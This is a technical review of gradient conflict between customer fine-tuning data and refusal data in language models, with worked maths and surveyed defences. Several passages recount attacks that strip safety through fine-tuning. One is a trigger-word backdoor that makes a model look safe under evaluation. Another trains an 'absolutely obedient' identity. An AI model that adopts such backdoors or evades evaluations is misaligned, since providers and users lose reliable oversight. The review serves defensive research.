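# Gradient conflict between safety and task objectives in language model fine-tuning

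## Fine-tuning on user data and refusals at the same time

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. When a company fine-tunes a model for a customer, the customer's examples and the company's own examples of refusing harmful requests can push the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) in opposing directions. This is called gradient conflict, where the change that best fits the model to one set of examples makes it worse on another. Models often become more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Several research groups attribute this to gradient conflict, but how much of the effect it explains is unsettled.

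The usual commercial arrangement is called fine-tuning as a service. A provider has an aligned model, which it has already trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A customer uploads a file of prompts and answers, the provider runs the training, and the customer then sends prompts to the resulting model without holding its weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, and Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, both start from this arrangement and point out that the provider hosts the tuned model and may be liable for its output.

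The user data is the customer's file, which might contain labelled film reviews. One example might pair the prompt "Positive or negative? A warm, funny film with a fine cast" with the answer "positive". The provider wants the tuned model to do this task and still refuse harmful requests. To help with that, it has a small collection of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Many papers call this collection alignment data, but refusal data is a plainer name. In one such pair from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the prompt asks for a list of the worst insults, and the answer declines and recommends kindness.

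In the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do), the customer controls only the uploaded file. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rules out any influence on the architecture, loss function or optimisation. The file may contain harmful prompts with compliant answers, and their share of the file is called the harmful ratio. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot easily separate the harmful examples from the rest, since otherwise it could delete them.

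Harmful examples and refusal pairs have similar prompts but opposite answers, which is the most obvious reason to expect the two sets to work against each other. The prompts are especially similar in the experiments by Yi and colleagues, who took both sets from an enriched version of a dataset called BeaverTails. The test prompts also come from BeaverTails. A real provider would not know so exactly which harms a customer's file contained, so this design probably makes the defence look more effective than it would be in practice.

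### The attack of 2023 and the services of 2026

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples and made it comply with most of the harmful requests it was tested on. They took harmful instructions with compliant answers from a public dataset and added a standing instruction that the model should always do as users ask. They then submitted the file to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose moderation of training data at the time did not block it. Five passes over the ten examples cost less than $0.20. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 330 harmful test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, the same method took five training steps and raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%.

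Two other results in the same work bear more directly on conflict. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo for ten passes on ten examples with no harmful content, which taught it to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent", brought the share to 87.3%. A single pass over Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Any explanation for the loss of refusals therefore has to account for cases where customers supply no harmful data.

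GPT-3.5 Turbo and the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues attacked are both close to retirement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, cut off those that had not recently used a tuned model on July 2, and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that the company tests each model after training in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI also seems to screen uploads. In an October 2025 forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe when the customer considered it clean.

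Other providers have similar checks, though there is less evidence about them. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure service in March 2025 documentation that a job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and that there is a further evaluation before deployment. Google still offered supervised tuning of its Gemini models in July 2026, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* mentions an optional evaluation after a job finishes.

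Checks of this kind are known to miss models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose prompts ended in three trigger words, together with 100 refusals to prompts without the trigger. The tuned model gave the worst grade of answer to 4.2% of test prompts without the trigger words and 63.3% with them. The refusals helped the attacker by making the model look safe when the trigger was absent. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives the same warning, and lists adding safety data during training as one of several alternatives to filters and tests. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention adding refusals to a customer's data. Joint training on the two sets is therefore best described as a research proposal that has been well studied on open models but that providers are not known to use.

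### Loss, gradient and angle

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the answer in an example. The loss on one example adds up, over the tokens of the answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token:

loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer)

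A token that the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A low loss on the refusal data means the model gives those refusals high probability.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for every weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Taken together they point in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

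θ ← θ − η · g

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate. The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step (0.00001 in the experiments by Yi and colleagues). A step normally uses a batch of a few examples, and an epoch is a full pass over the data. The user gradient, g_u, comes from the loss on user data, and the safety gradient, g_s, comes from the loss on refusal data.

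Two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of their weight-by-weight products, is negative. Suppose a model had only two weights, with user-loss gradient g_u = (3, 1) and refusal-loss gradient g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The gradients have opposite signs on the first weight and the same sign on the second, but the first product is slightly larger in magnitude, so the sum is negative. A small enough gradient descent step on the user loss would therefore increase the refusal loss.

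The inner product grows with the length of either gradient, so researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which divides it by both lengths:

cos(g_u, g_s) = (g_u · g_s) / (‖g_u‖ ‖g_s‖)

The cosine ranges from −1 for exactly opposed gradients to 1 for gradients that point the same way, and is 0 for gradients at right angles. In the example, the lengths are √10 and √5 and the cosine is about −0.14, a mild conflict. Dividing by the lengths removes information about the gradients' size, so two user gradients can have the same cosine with the safety gradient even if one is ten times as long. With plain gradient steps, the longer one does ten times the damage.

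Huang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both add two common tools, LoRA and AdamW, to this basic procedure. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the gradients have entries only for those matrices. AdamW is an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient according to its recent size, so the step does not point exactly against the gradient.

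### One objective, three ways to train on it

The provider wants a low loss on both sets of data. The standard way to write this down is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = L_u(θ) + w · L_s(θ)

L_u is the average loss on the user data, L_s is the average loss on the refusal data, and w is the safety weight. Yi and colleagues set w to 1 by default, and Huang and colleagues simply add the two losses, which is equivalent to w = 1. Zhang and colleagues multiply the safety loss by α and the user loss by 1 − α, which corresponds to w = α / (1 − α), apart from an overall scale that the learning rate can absorb.

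The objective does not determine the right value of w. When Zhang and colleagues varied α for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task, a fairly wide range of values worked for code generation but only a narrow range for mathematics, and the acceptable ranges for some tasks barely overlapped. They describe task performance as rising and safety as falling as α increases, but their formula implies the reverse. The result is still evidence that the balance depends on the task, but it is not a guide to particular values.

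The simplest way to train on user data and refusals together is to put them in one dataset. Bianchi and colleagues did this with a method that later papers call SafeInstr (or, in one case, SafeTune). They took 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to elicit harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase them as instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals, and reviewed the responses by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Adding 100 pairs made the model's responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful without visibly lowering scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 pairs, the model refused more than half of a set of 50 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

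These models had no prior safety training, and the Alpaca data was not an attack. The result shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusal, but defending refusals against data that trains the opposite is harder. Qi and colleagues tested this harder case by mixing the same refusal pairs with 100 harmful examples and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. With 10 refusals, 72.1% of test answers still got the worst grade, compared with 26.4% with 50 refusals and 23.0% with 100. Even with one refusal for every harmful example, the rate remained far above the model's original 1.8%, and the second fifty refusals lowered it by only 3.4 percentage points. They find this unsurprising, because the original model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a longer process than imitating written refusals.

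Mixing refusals into the user data sets the safety weight w implicitly. If every example counts equally, n_s refusals among n_u user examples give a weight of n_s / n_u, which ranges from 0.005 to 0.1 for Bianchi and colleagues. Yi and colleagues use 100 refusals and 1,000 user examples, so their SafeInstr baseline would have a weight of about 0.1 if each example appears once per epoch, while their own method uses a weight of 1.

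A provider can instead draw one batch from each dataset at every step, compute g_u and g_s separately, and move the weights against g_u + w · g_s. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, this is ordinary training on the joint objective, but every step has to process a batch of refusals. The provider can set w directly and has access to the two gradients before they are added, so it can measure the angle between them or change one of them. The remaining option is to alternate between the datasets, as Huang and colleagues do, taking some number of steps on refusals and then some number on user data.

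### How the experiments measure safety and task performance

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of such prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. In practice the two are similar, since Zhang and colleagues also use a classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful. The "harmfulness score" that Qi and colleagues use has a similar name but is a grade from 1 to 5.

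| Work | Measure | Judge | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | share of answers graded 5 out of 5 | GPT-4 | 330, in 11 categories |
| Huang and colleagues | harmful score | BeaverTails moderation model | malicious instructions not seen in training |
| Yi and colleagues | harmful score | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1,000 from BeaverTails |
| Zhang and colleagues | attack success rate | HarmBench classifier | HEx-PHI, the set by Qi and colleagues |

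Numbers from different rows are hard to compare, partly because the starting models differ. Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, and their model has a harmful score of 34.6% after fine-tuning on entirely clean data. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which begins with an attack success rate of 1.5%. Comparing methods within one paper is much safer.

Task accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on held-out examples of the customer's task, such as the 872 film-review sentences in the experiments by Yi and colleagues. Summaries and code have no single correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues measure word overlap with a reference text. Accuracy on a narrow task would not show the exaggerated refusals that Bianchi and colleagues found. A provider also cannot detect an attack from task accuracy. When Huang and colleagues raised the harmful ratio from 0 to 0.3 without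 any defence, the harmful score rose from 34.6% to 53.6%, but task accuracy was 95.3% at both ratios.

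## Theory: what opposed gradients do to a training step

If the user gradient and the safety gradient conflict, a small step on the user data alone raises the safety loss. In joint training, though, every step also includes the safety gradient, and that part of the step lowers the safety loss. Which effect is larger depends on the angle between the gradients, their lengths, and the safety weight w.

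### When a joint step raises the safety loss

One plain gradient step on the joint objective changes the weights by −η(g_u + w · g_s). For a small enough step, any loss changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. For the safety loss this gives

change in L_s ≈ −η (g_u · g_s + w ‖g_s‖²)

The term w‖g_s‖² cannot be negative, so the safety loss rises only if the gradients conflict and their inner product is larger in magnitude than w‖g_s‖². Since the inner product equals ‖g_u‖ ‖g_s‖ cos(g_u, g_s), this amounts to a negative cosine together with

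‖g_u‖ / ‖g_s‖ > w / |cos(g_u, g_s)|

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine between the safety and user gradients of −0.05 when a quarter of the user data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. With w = 1, the safety loss rises only if the user gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient in the first case, or more than 6.25 times as long in the second. Their table lists cosines but not gradient lengths, so we can't tell from it whether the joint step raised the safety loss. A joint step can lower both losses even when the gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues write that under conflict an update that improves one objective will necessarily harm the other, which is true of a small step along either gradient alone.

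A model with two weights can show both outcomes. Let the safety gradient be g_s = (1, 0), the user gradient be g_u = (−2, 3), and w = 1. The cosine is about −0.55, so the safety loss rises if the user gradient is more than 1.8 times as long as the safety gradient, and here it is 3.6 times as long. The sum of the gradients is (−1, 3). A step against it raises the safety loss by η and lowers the user loss by 11η, so the joint loss falls by 10η even though the model has become worse at refusing.

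Now let w = 3 with the same two gradients. The combined direction becomes (1, 3), the safety loss falls by η and the user loss falls by 7η. Here, any w between 2 and 6.5 lowers both losses. Such a range exists at every step unless the gradients are exactly opposed, and its upper end is 1/cos² times its lower end. That factor is about 39 at a cosine of −0.16 and 400 at −0.05, so when conflict is mild, a wide range of safety weights lowers both losses. But the position of the range depends on the lengths of the gradients, which change during training.

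The analysis so far assumes plain gradient steps. Yi and colleagues write their algorithm with plain steps but train with AdamW. Leaving aside its averaging over recent steps, AdamW multiplies the gradient for each weight by a positive factor, so each term in the relevant inner product is multiplied by the same factor. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2), used earlier to illustrate conflict, have an inner product of −3 + 2 = −1. If AdamW shrank the first coordinate to a third, the result would be −1 + 2 = 1, and the step on user data would lower the refusal loss. The cosine between raw gradients is therefore only a rough guide to what an AdamW step does.

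### Why a well-aligned model has a short safety gradient

A length ratio of 20 is plausible because a model that already refuses reliably has little left to learn from refusal data. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This error is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −0.001 at p = 0.999. The weight gradient is computed from these errors, so it is short when the model is confident and correct. An unfamiliar task, or a compliant answer to a harmful prompt, produces much larger errors. The user gradient can therefore outweigh the safety gradient more easily when the model is better aligned.

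There is indirect evidence for this in a language model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model before and after training it on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. From the gradients for 100 refusal examples, they computed the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of each gradient with itself. Its largest eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the gradients along the direction where they are strongest. In most layers, this eigenvalue was roughly 100 times smaller after training.

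The squared length of the average gradient in a block of weights cannot exceed that eigenvalue, so the upper limit on the length of the safety gradient fell about tenfold. The actual length could have fallen by more or less. The 100 examples also came from the set that Guo and colleagues had trained on, where the gradients should be shortest.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason the safety gradient is small, based on a mathematical analysis of alignment training. Once an answer begins with the words of a refusal, even a model without safety training tends to continue refusing. The later tokens therefore have small gradients, and most of the learning signal comes from the first few. If the loss averages over all the tokens of a long refusal, that signal is diluted and the safety gradient becomes even smaller.

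In the main method of Yi and colleagues, the safety gradient starts at exactly zero. Their safety loss is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities on harmful prompts have moved from the original model's. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the loss is at its minimum. The cosine between the safety and task gradients is undefined at that point because the safety gradient has zero length.

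### How harmful examples enter the user gradient

The user loss is an average over examples, so the user gradient is an average too. If a fraction p of the user data is harmful, then

g_u = (1 − p) · g_benign + p · g_harmful

where g_benign and g_harmful are the average gradients on the harmless and the harmful examples. Taking the inner product with the safety gradient gives

g_u · g_s = (1 − p) · (g_benign · g_s) + p · (g_harmful · g_s)

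At fixed weights, the inner product therefore changes linearly with the harmful ratio p, but the cosine does not, because p also changes the length of the user gradient. Suppose g_benign = (0, 3), g_harmful = (−4, 3) and g_s = (1, 0). An even mixture then has the user gradient (−2, 3) from the earlier example.

| Harmful ratio p | Inner product | Cosine | Change in safety loss, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
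| 0 | 0 | 0 | −η |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.55 | +η |
| 1 | −4 | −0.80 | +3η |

The gradients begin to conflict with the first harmful example, but the safety loss rises only when the harmful ratio p exceeds 0.25. Joint training can therefore protect refusals at a low ratio and fail at a higher one, even with the same method and kind of data. The threshold is proportional to w and to the length of the safety gradient, so a model with a safety gradient half as long would have a threshold of p = 0.125.

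The formula holds if every example has equal weight in the loss. If the training code averages over tokens instead of examples, the p in the formula becomes the harmful share of the tokens. Film-review labels are one word long, so if compliant answers to harmful requests are each a paragraph long, this share would be far higher than the harmful share of the examples.

Because the average gradient is made up of gradients from single examples, each example's contribution to the conflict can be estimated separately. *GradShield* (2026) estimates how harmful a training example is by taking the inner product between the update it induces and the gradient of a safety score. An example counts as harmful if the two point in opposite directions. To save compute, the method calculates the gradients only on the initial model and with a single safety example, though the model and its safety gradient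 both change during training.

### Exact opposition at the end of training

A stationary point of the joint objective is a place where its gradient is zero, and it is where training ends if it runs to completion. At such a point g_u + w · g_s = 0, or

g_u = −w · g_s

Either both gradients are zero or they are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1 and the user gradient w times as long as the safety gradient. Both can be zero only if the same weights suit both datasets, which is unlikely when the user data contains harmful examples. So if training succeeds on such data, it ends with the gradients exactly opposed.

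When one model is trained on several tasks, *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) defines a point as Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) describes it as a point where no task's loss can fall unless another's rises. Every locally optimal compromise is Pareto stationary, as *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes. Opposed gradients are therefore a normal sign of a trade-off, and they would also appear between two harmless tasks that compete for the same weights.

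A model with a single weight x is simple enough to follow through all of training. Let the safety loss be ½x² and the user loss ½(x − 1)², and start at x = 0, where the model refuses perfectly. The safety gradient is x and the user gradient is x − 1, so they have opposite signs between 0 and 1. At x = 0.01 the user gradient is 99 times as large in magnitude as the safety gradient, so the safety loss rises. As x increases, the safety gradient grows in magnitude and the user gradient shrinks, and training stops when the weighted gradients cancel. If the safety loss is multiplied by w = 1, this happens at x = 0.5, where the safety loss is 0.125. With w = 9 it happens at x = 0.1, where the safety loss is 0.005.

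In this example the conflict is a result of the drift as much as a cause of it. At x = 0 the safety gradient is zero and opposes nothing. It appears once the user data has moved the weight, and it points back towards the start. The KL loss of Yi and colleagues behaves similarly with billions of weights. Close to the starting point θ₀ its gradient is approximately F(θ − θ₀), where F is the Fisher matrix of the original model on the harmful prompts and has no negative eigenvalues. After one step on user data the weights have moved by −η · g_u. If the next user gradient is about the same, then

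g_u · g_s ≈ −η · g_uᵀ F g_u

This cosine can't be positive. Any user data that shifts the model's answers to harmful prompts will conflict with such a loss on the next step, even if the data contains nothing harmful. A negative cosine in the middle of a training run is therefore weak evidence about why the model began refusing less often.

Gradients can also be strongly opposed even when their measured cosine is near zero. The stationary-point result concerns gradients over all the data, while researchers usually measure them on small batches, which add random noise. Suppose two full gradients are exactly opposed and each batch adds independent noise three times as long as the gradient. The noise contributes almost nothing to the inner product but multiplies each gradient's length by about √10, so the typical measured cosine is about −0.1.

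### Curvature and the three conditions

The first-order formula treats the safety loss as a slope with a constant gradient. Over a longer step the gradient changes, and the next term in the expansion describes this. With d = g_u + w · g_s as the direction of the step,

change in L_s ≈ −η (g_s · d) + ½ η² dᵀ H_s d

H_s is the Hessian of the safety loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, and dᵀ H_s d is large when the loss curves steeply upwards along d. In the two-weight example with w = 3, the direction d is (1, 3) and the first-order change is −η. If the safety loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the second term is 5η². At η = 0.1 the safety loss falls by 0.05, but at η = 0.3 it rises by 0.15, so curvature can raise the safety loss even when the gradients do not conflict.

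The neglected term matters more when people apply the first-order formula to more than one step. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion between an initial model and its fine-tuned version, which are many steps apart. The error grows with the square of the distance between them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to safety entirely to curvature. The paper assumes that the aligned model is already optimal on the safety data, so the safety gradient is zero and the first-order term disappears. A displacement Δθ then raises the safety loss by about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. Moving the weights either way along a sharply curved direction harms refusals equally, and the total harm depends on how far the user data pushes the weights along the few sharp directions.

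If the user gradient has a component along those directions from the start, the displacement along them grows in proportion to training time t and the safety loss grows as t². Springer and colleagues are more interested in user data whose gradient initially has almost no such component. The user gradient changes as the weights move:

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t · g_u + ½ t² · H_u g_u

Here H_u is the Hessian of the user loss. Even if g_u has no component along the sharp directions, H_u g_u may have one. The displacement along those directions then grows as t² and the increase in safety loss as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies that increase by 16.

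The derivation covers only the early part of training and assumes that H_u g_u has a sizeable component along the sharp directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity in the models they tested. They did not measure the bending, because doing so for a language model required too much compute, and the fourth-power law is still a prediction.

Zhang and colleagues reach a more reassuring result from a related calculation. If a step has no component along the safety gradient, the safety loss can rise by at most half its maximum curvature times the squared length of the step. A lower learning rate also lowers the limit on the total rise over a whole run. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues assume that training removes the opposing component afresh at every step, whereas Springer and colleagues describe drift that occurs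 even when a method identifies the dangerous directions once, at the start.

Curvature may also change during training. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their aligned model on 100 ordinary examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer. They interpret this as the safety loss becoming sharper. But their matrix consists of products of gradients on the refusal answers, and those gradients grow whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse, so part of the increase could be the safety gradient growing back as the model drifts.

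The best-known account of how conflict and curvature combine is that of Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, who studied networks that learn several tasks at once. They state plainly that conflict is not harmful on its own, since the average of the gradients is still a correct direction for lowering the average loss. They propose that it becomes harmful when three conditions coincide:

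- The gradients have a negative cosine.
- One gradient is much longer than the other.
- The joint loss has high positive curvature along the step.

The longer gradient then determines most of the step. Because of the curvature, the task it belongs to improves by less than the first-order formula predicts and the other task deteriorates by more. Yu and colleagues measure the difference in length by

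Φ = 2 ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. In a two-dimensional illustration, where each loss is a deep curved valley, the Adam optimiser (the predecessor of AdamW) descends into one valley and stalls before it reaches the place where the two meet. Yu and colleagues also looked at the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. The curvature stayed positive and increased. When the gradients conflicted, their cosine was usually at or below −Φ until training began to succeed on the second task.

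This supports the hypothesis, but only for tasks the network has yet to learn. A model in fine-tuning already refuses harmful requests, and the provider is worried about losing that ability. A stalled optimiser would be a different problem, and a stall near the start would keep the model safe.

Yu and colleagues also prove that removing the opposing part of each gradient gives a lower joint loss after one step than ordinary training does, if the three conditions hold strongly enough and the learning rate is large enough. The cosine must be no higher than −Φ, which means that one gradient must be at least 12 times as long as the other at a cosine of −0.16, and 40 times as long at −0.05. The theorem's curvature requirement is stricter, and can hold only if the ratio is at least about 25 at −0.16 or 80 at −0.05. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so projection could help even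 when they aren't met. But the guarantee covers only the sum of the two losses, and a provider who cares about refusals needs to know about the safety loss separately.

### Four meanings of instability

Springer and colleagues use the term "alignment instability condition" for the circumstances in which the safety loss rises during training. Yi and colleagues describe a similar rise in the harmful score at a harmful ratio of 0.25. In the one-weight example, the safety loss rises from 0 to 0.125 even though the optimisation is stable and follows a smooth path to the minimum of the joint objective. This kind of rise means that, at the current w, the joint objective is lower with worse refusals and a better fit to the user data, so a better optimiser would only reach the same minimum faster.

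Oscillation depends on step size and noise. In the one-weight example, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η(1 + w). With w = 1, the weight swings from one side of the minimum to the other once η exceeds 0.5, and the swings grow once η exceeds 1. Raising w to 9 lowers these limits to 0.1 and 0.2, so a provider who increases the safety weight to protect refusals can cause oscillation. Random batches can also cause oscillation. With a harmful ratio of 0.1 and ten examples per batch, about a third of the batches contain no harmful example. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine oscillates around zero from step to step. This could be noise from random batches, and it does not imply that either loss oscillates.

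Training can also fail to approach a stationary point, and here conflict is an unlikely culprit. If M is the maximum curvature of the joint loss, a full-data gradient step with η no larger than 1/M lowers that loss by at least

½ η ‖g_u + w · g_s‖²

The joint loss can't fall below zero, so its gradient must become arbitrarily small if training continues long enough, whatever the angle between g_u and g_s. Many fine-tuning runs stop before that happens. Conflict can slow progress because opposed gradients partly cancel. In the two-weight example with w = 1, the squared length of the sum is 10, but it would be 14 if the gradients were perpendicular. If a run never settles, the cause must be something other than conflict, such as steps that are too long, noisy batches with a fixed learning rate, or a procedure that alternates between the datasets instead of adding their gradients.

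Zhang and colleagues use "trade-off instability" to describe a difference between runs. Each run may be smooth, but the outcome depends on w and, as noted earlier, the right w depends on the task. They attribute this to fixed weighting, which ignores the directions of the gradients. Differences in scale alone can produce the same pattern. If the user loss in the one-weight example is ten times as steep, at 5(x − 1)², training stops at x = 10/(10 + w), and w must be 10 to reach the compromise that w = 1 gave before. The cosine between the gradients is −1 in both versions. Tasks whose losses differ in steepness would need different safety weights even if their gradients made the same angle with the safety gradient.

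## Measurements of the angle between the two gradients

Researchers have measured the angle between the user gradient and the safety gradient in several open models. The cosines they report for whole models are small, and they disagree about whether harmless user data conflicts with refusals. Both the small values and the disagreement are due in large part to how they measure the angle.

### What goes into one cosine

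The cosine between the two gradients depends on which weights they cover, how many examples go into each, which safety loss the researcher chose and how far training has progressed.

Yi et al. and Zhang et al. both measured the angle before designing their defences. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) tracked it during training on film reviews. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) measured it separately in each attention head, one of the units in a layer that control how much each token draws on earlier ones.

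| Work | Model | Weights | Safety loss | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | LoRA, rank 8 | refusals or KL | film reviews plus harmful examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | whole model | refusals | harmful examples, maths, code |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, rank 32 | refusals plus two further terms | film reviews |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | one matrix in each head | refusals | general knowledge questions |

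The measured angle can depend on which weights are included. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between gradients on ordinary instructions and the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pre-alignment weights. The cosines were close to zero over billions of weights. When they kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most, the cosines in Qwen2.5-7B were 0.12 and 0.28 for two matrices in the last layer, but −0.004 in the middle layers.

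LoRA multiplies two small matrices, one of which normally starts at zero, so the gradient of the other is zero at the first step. A cosine between the two gradients at that step therefore covers only half of the trainable matrices.

Processing the cosines afterwards can also change their signs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the gradients of 800 single examples on one attention matrix with over 26 million weights. Half of the examples are insecure code, and half are the same kind of code written for teaching. The paper then subtracts each column's average from the entries in that column of the cosine table. This makes some entries negative even if every original cosine was positive, so a negative entry no longer implies conflict.

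### Cosines at different harmful ratios

In the clearest published measurements, by Yi and colleagues, the cosine between the two gradients fell steadily from 0.02 with no harmful examples in the user data to −0.16 when all the examples were harmful. It fell by 0.07 over the first quarter of that range and by only 0.03 over the last, although they describe the conflict as growing in direct proportion to the share of harmful examples.

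The earlier formula that splits the user gradient into a harmless and a harmful part explains this shape. We can calculate the intermediate cosines from the cosines at the two ends of the range, the length of the harmful gradient relative to the harmless one, and the angle between these two gradients. The table compares the measured values with two versions of this calculation. The first assumes the two gradients are equally long and perpendicular. The second assumes the harmful gradient is 1.7 times as long as the harmless one and has a cosine of 0.95 with it.

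| Harmful ratio | Measured | Equal and perpendicular | Harmful part longer, nearly parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The second version matches to two decimal places, but two adjustable numbers can easily fit three points. A cosine of 0.5 between the harmless and harmful gradients, with a length ratio of 1.5, also fits to within about 0.01. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about the angle between them, but they do suggest that the harmful gradient is longer. In both fits, conflict begins when 7 or 8% of the examples are harmful.

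Yi and colleagues don't say at which step they took these measurements, or whether they used the ordinary refusal loss or their KL loss. As noted earlier, the KL loss should not give a positive cosine early in training, so the value of 0.02 on harmless data suggests they used the ordinary refusal loss, unless that value is positive only by chance.

They also tracked the cosine during a run with a harmful ratio of 0.25, and it stayed negative throughout. They removed the opposing part of the user gradient at every step of that run, so the weights took a different path than they would have in ordinary joint training. If they used the KL loss, as their full method does, one would also expect a negative cosine from almost any user data.

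### What a cosine of −0.05 means

A cosine of −0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 93 degrees, only 3 degrees past perpendicular, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are typically even closer to perpendicular. Their cosine has a typical magnitude of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Rank-8 LoRA on Gemma-3-4B trains between 4 and 15 million parameters, depending on which matrices it is applied to. In ten million dimensions, a typical random cosine has a magnitude of about 0.0003, so −0.05 is roughly 160 times larger in magnitude.

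This comparison overstates how certain the result is, because gradients are not random vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. If two unrelated gradients were each spread over the same 400 directions, their cosine would typically be about 0.05 in magnitude, positive or negative. A better test would compare the safety gradient with gradients from many unrelated datasets and check whether harmful data stands out. The cosine falls steadily as the harmful ratio rises, which is some evidence that harmful data does stand out, since five values are unlikely to fall in order by chance.

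Noise from small batches has the opposite effect and, as noted earlier, makes real conflict look weaker. If cos_true is the cosine over the full datasets, the measured cosine is approximately

cos_measured ≈ cos_true · √(r_u · r_s)

Here r_u is the cosine between the gradients of two independent batches of user data, and r_s is the same quantity for refusals. Statisticians use the same correction for correlations between unreliable measurements. Suppose two batches of user data had a cosine of 0.1, and two batches of refusals had a cosine of 0.4. The square root of their product would be 0.2, so a measured cosine of −0.05 would correspond to a true cosine of −0.25. The table by Yi and colleagues has only the cosine between the two datasets, so it can't be corrected this way.

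Batch size alone can produce large differences between studies. Yi and colleagues trained with batches of 10, while Cai and colleagues used 500 examples from each dataset. If the noise in a batch of 10 is three times as long as the true gradient for both the safety and task objectives, a true cosine of −0.31 would appear as −0.03 with 10 examples and −0.26 with 500.

Noise also affects the outcome of training less than it affects a single measurement. The run by Yi and colleagues takes about 1,000 steps, over which the noise partly cancels while any consistent push against refusals adds up. Springer and colleagues argue similarly that random updates would barely overlap with the few directions on which refusals depend, yet training on ordinary instructions can damage refusals within a handful of steps. The overlap between real updates and those directions must therefore be larger than chance,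 even if a cosine over the whole model looks negligible.

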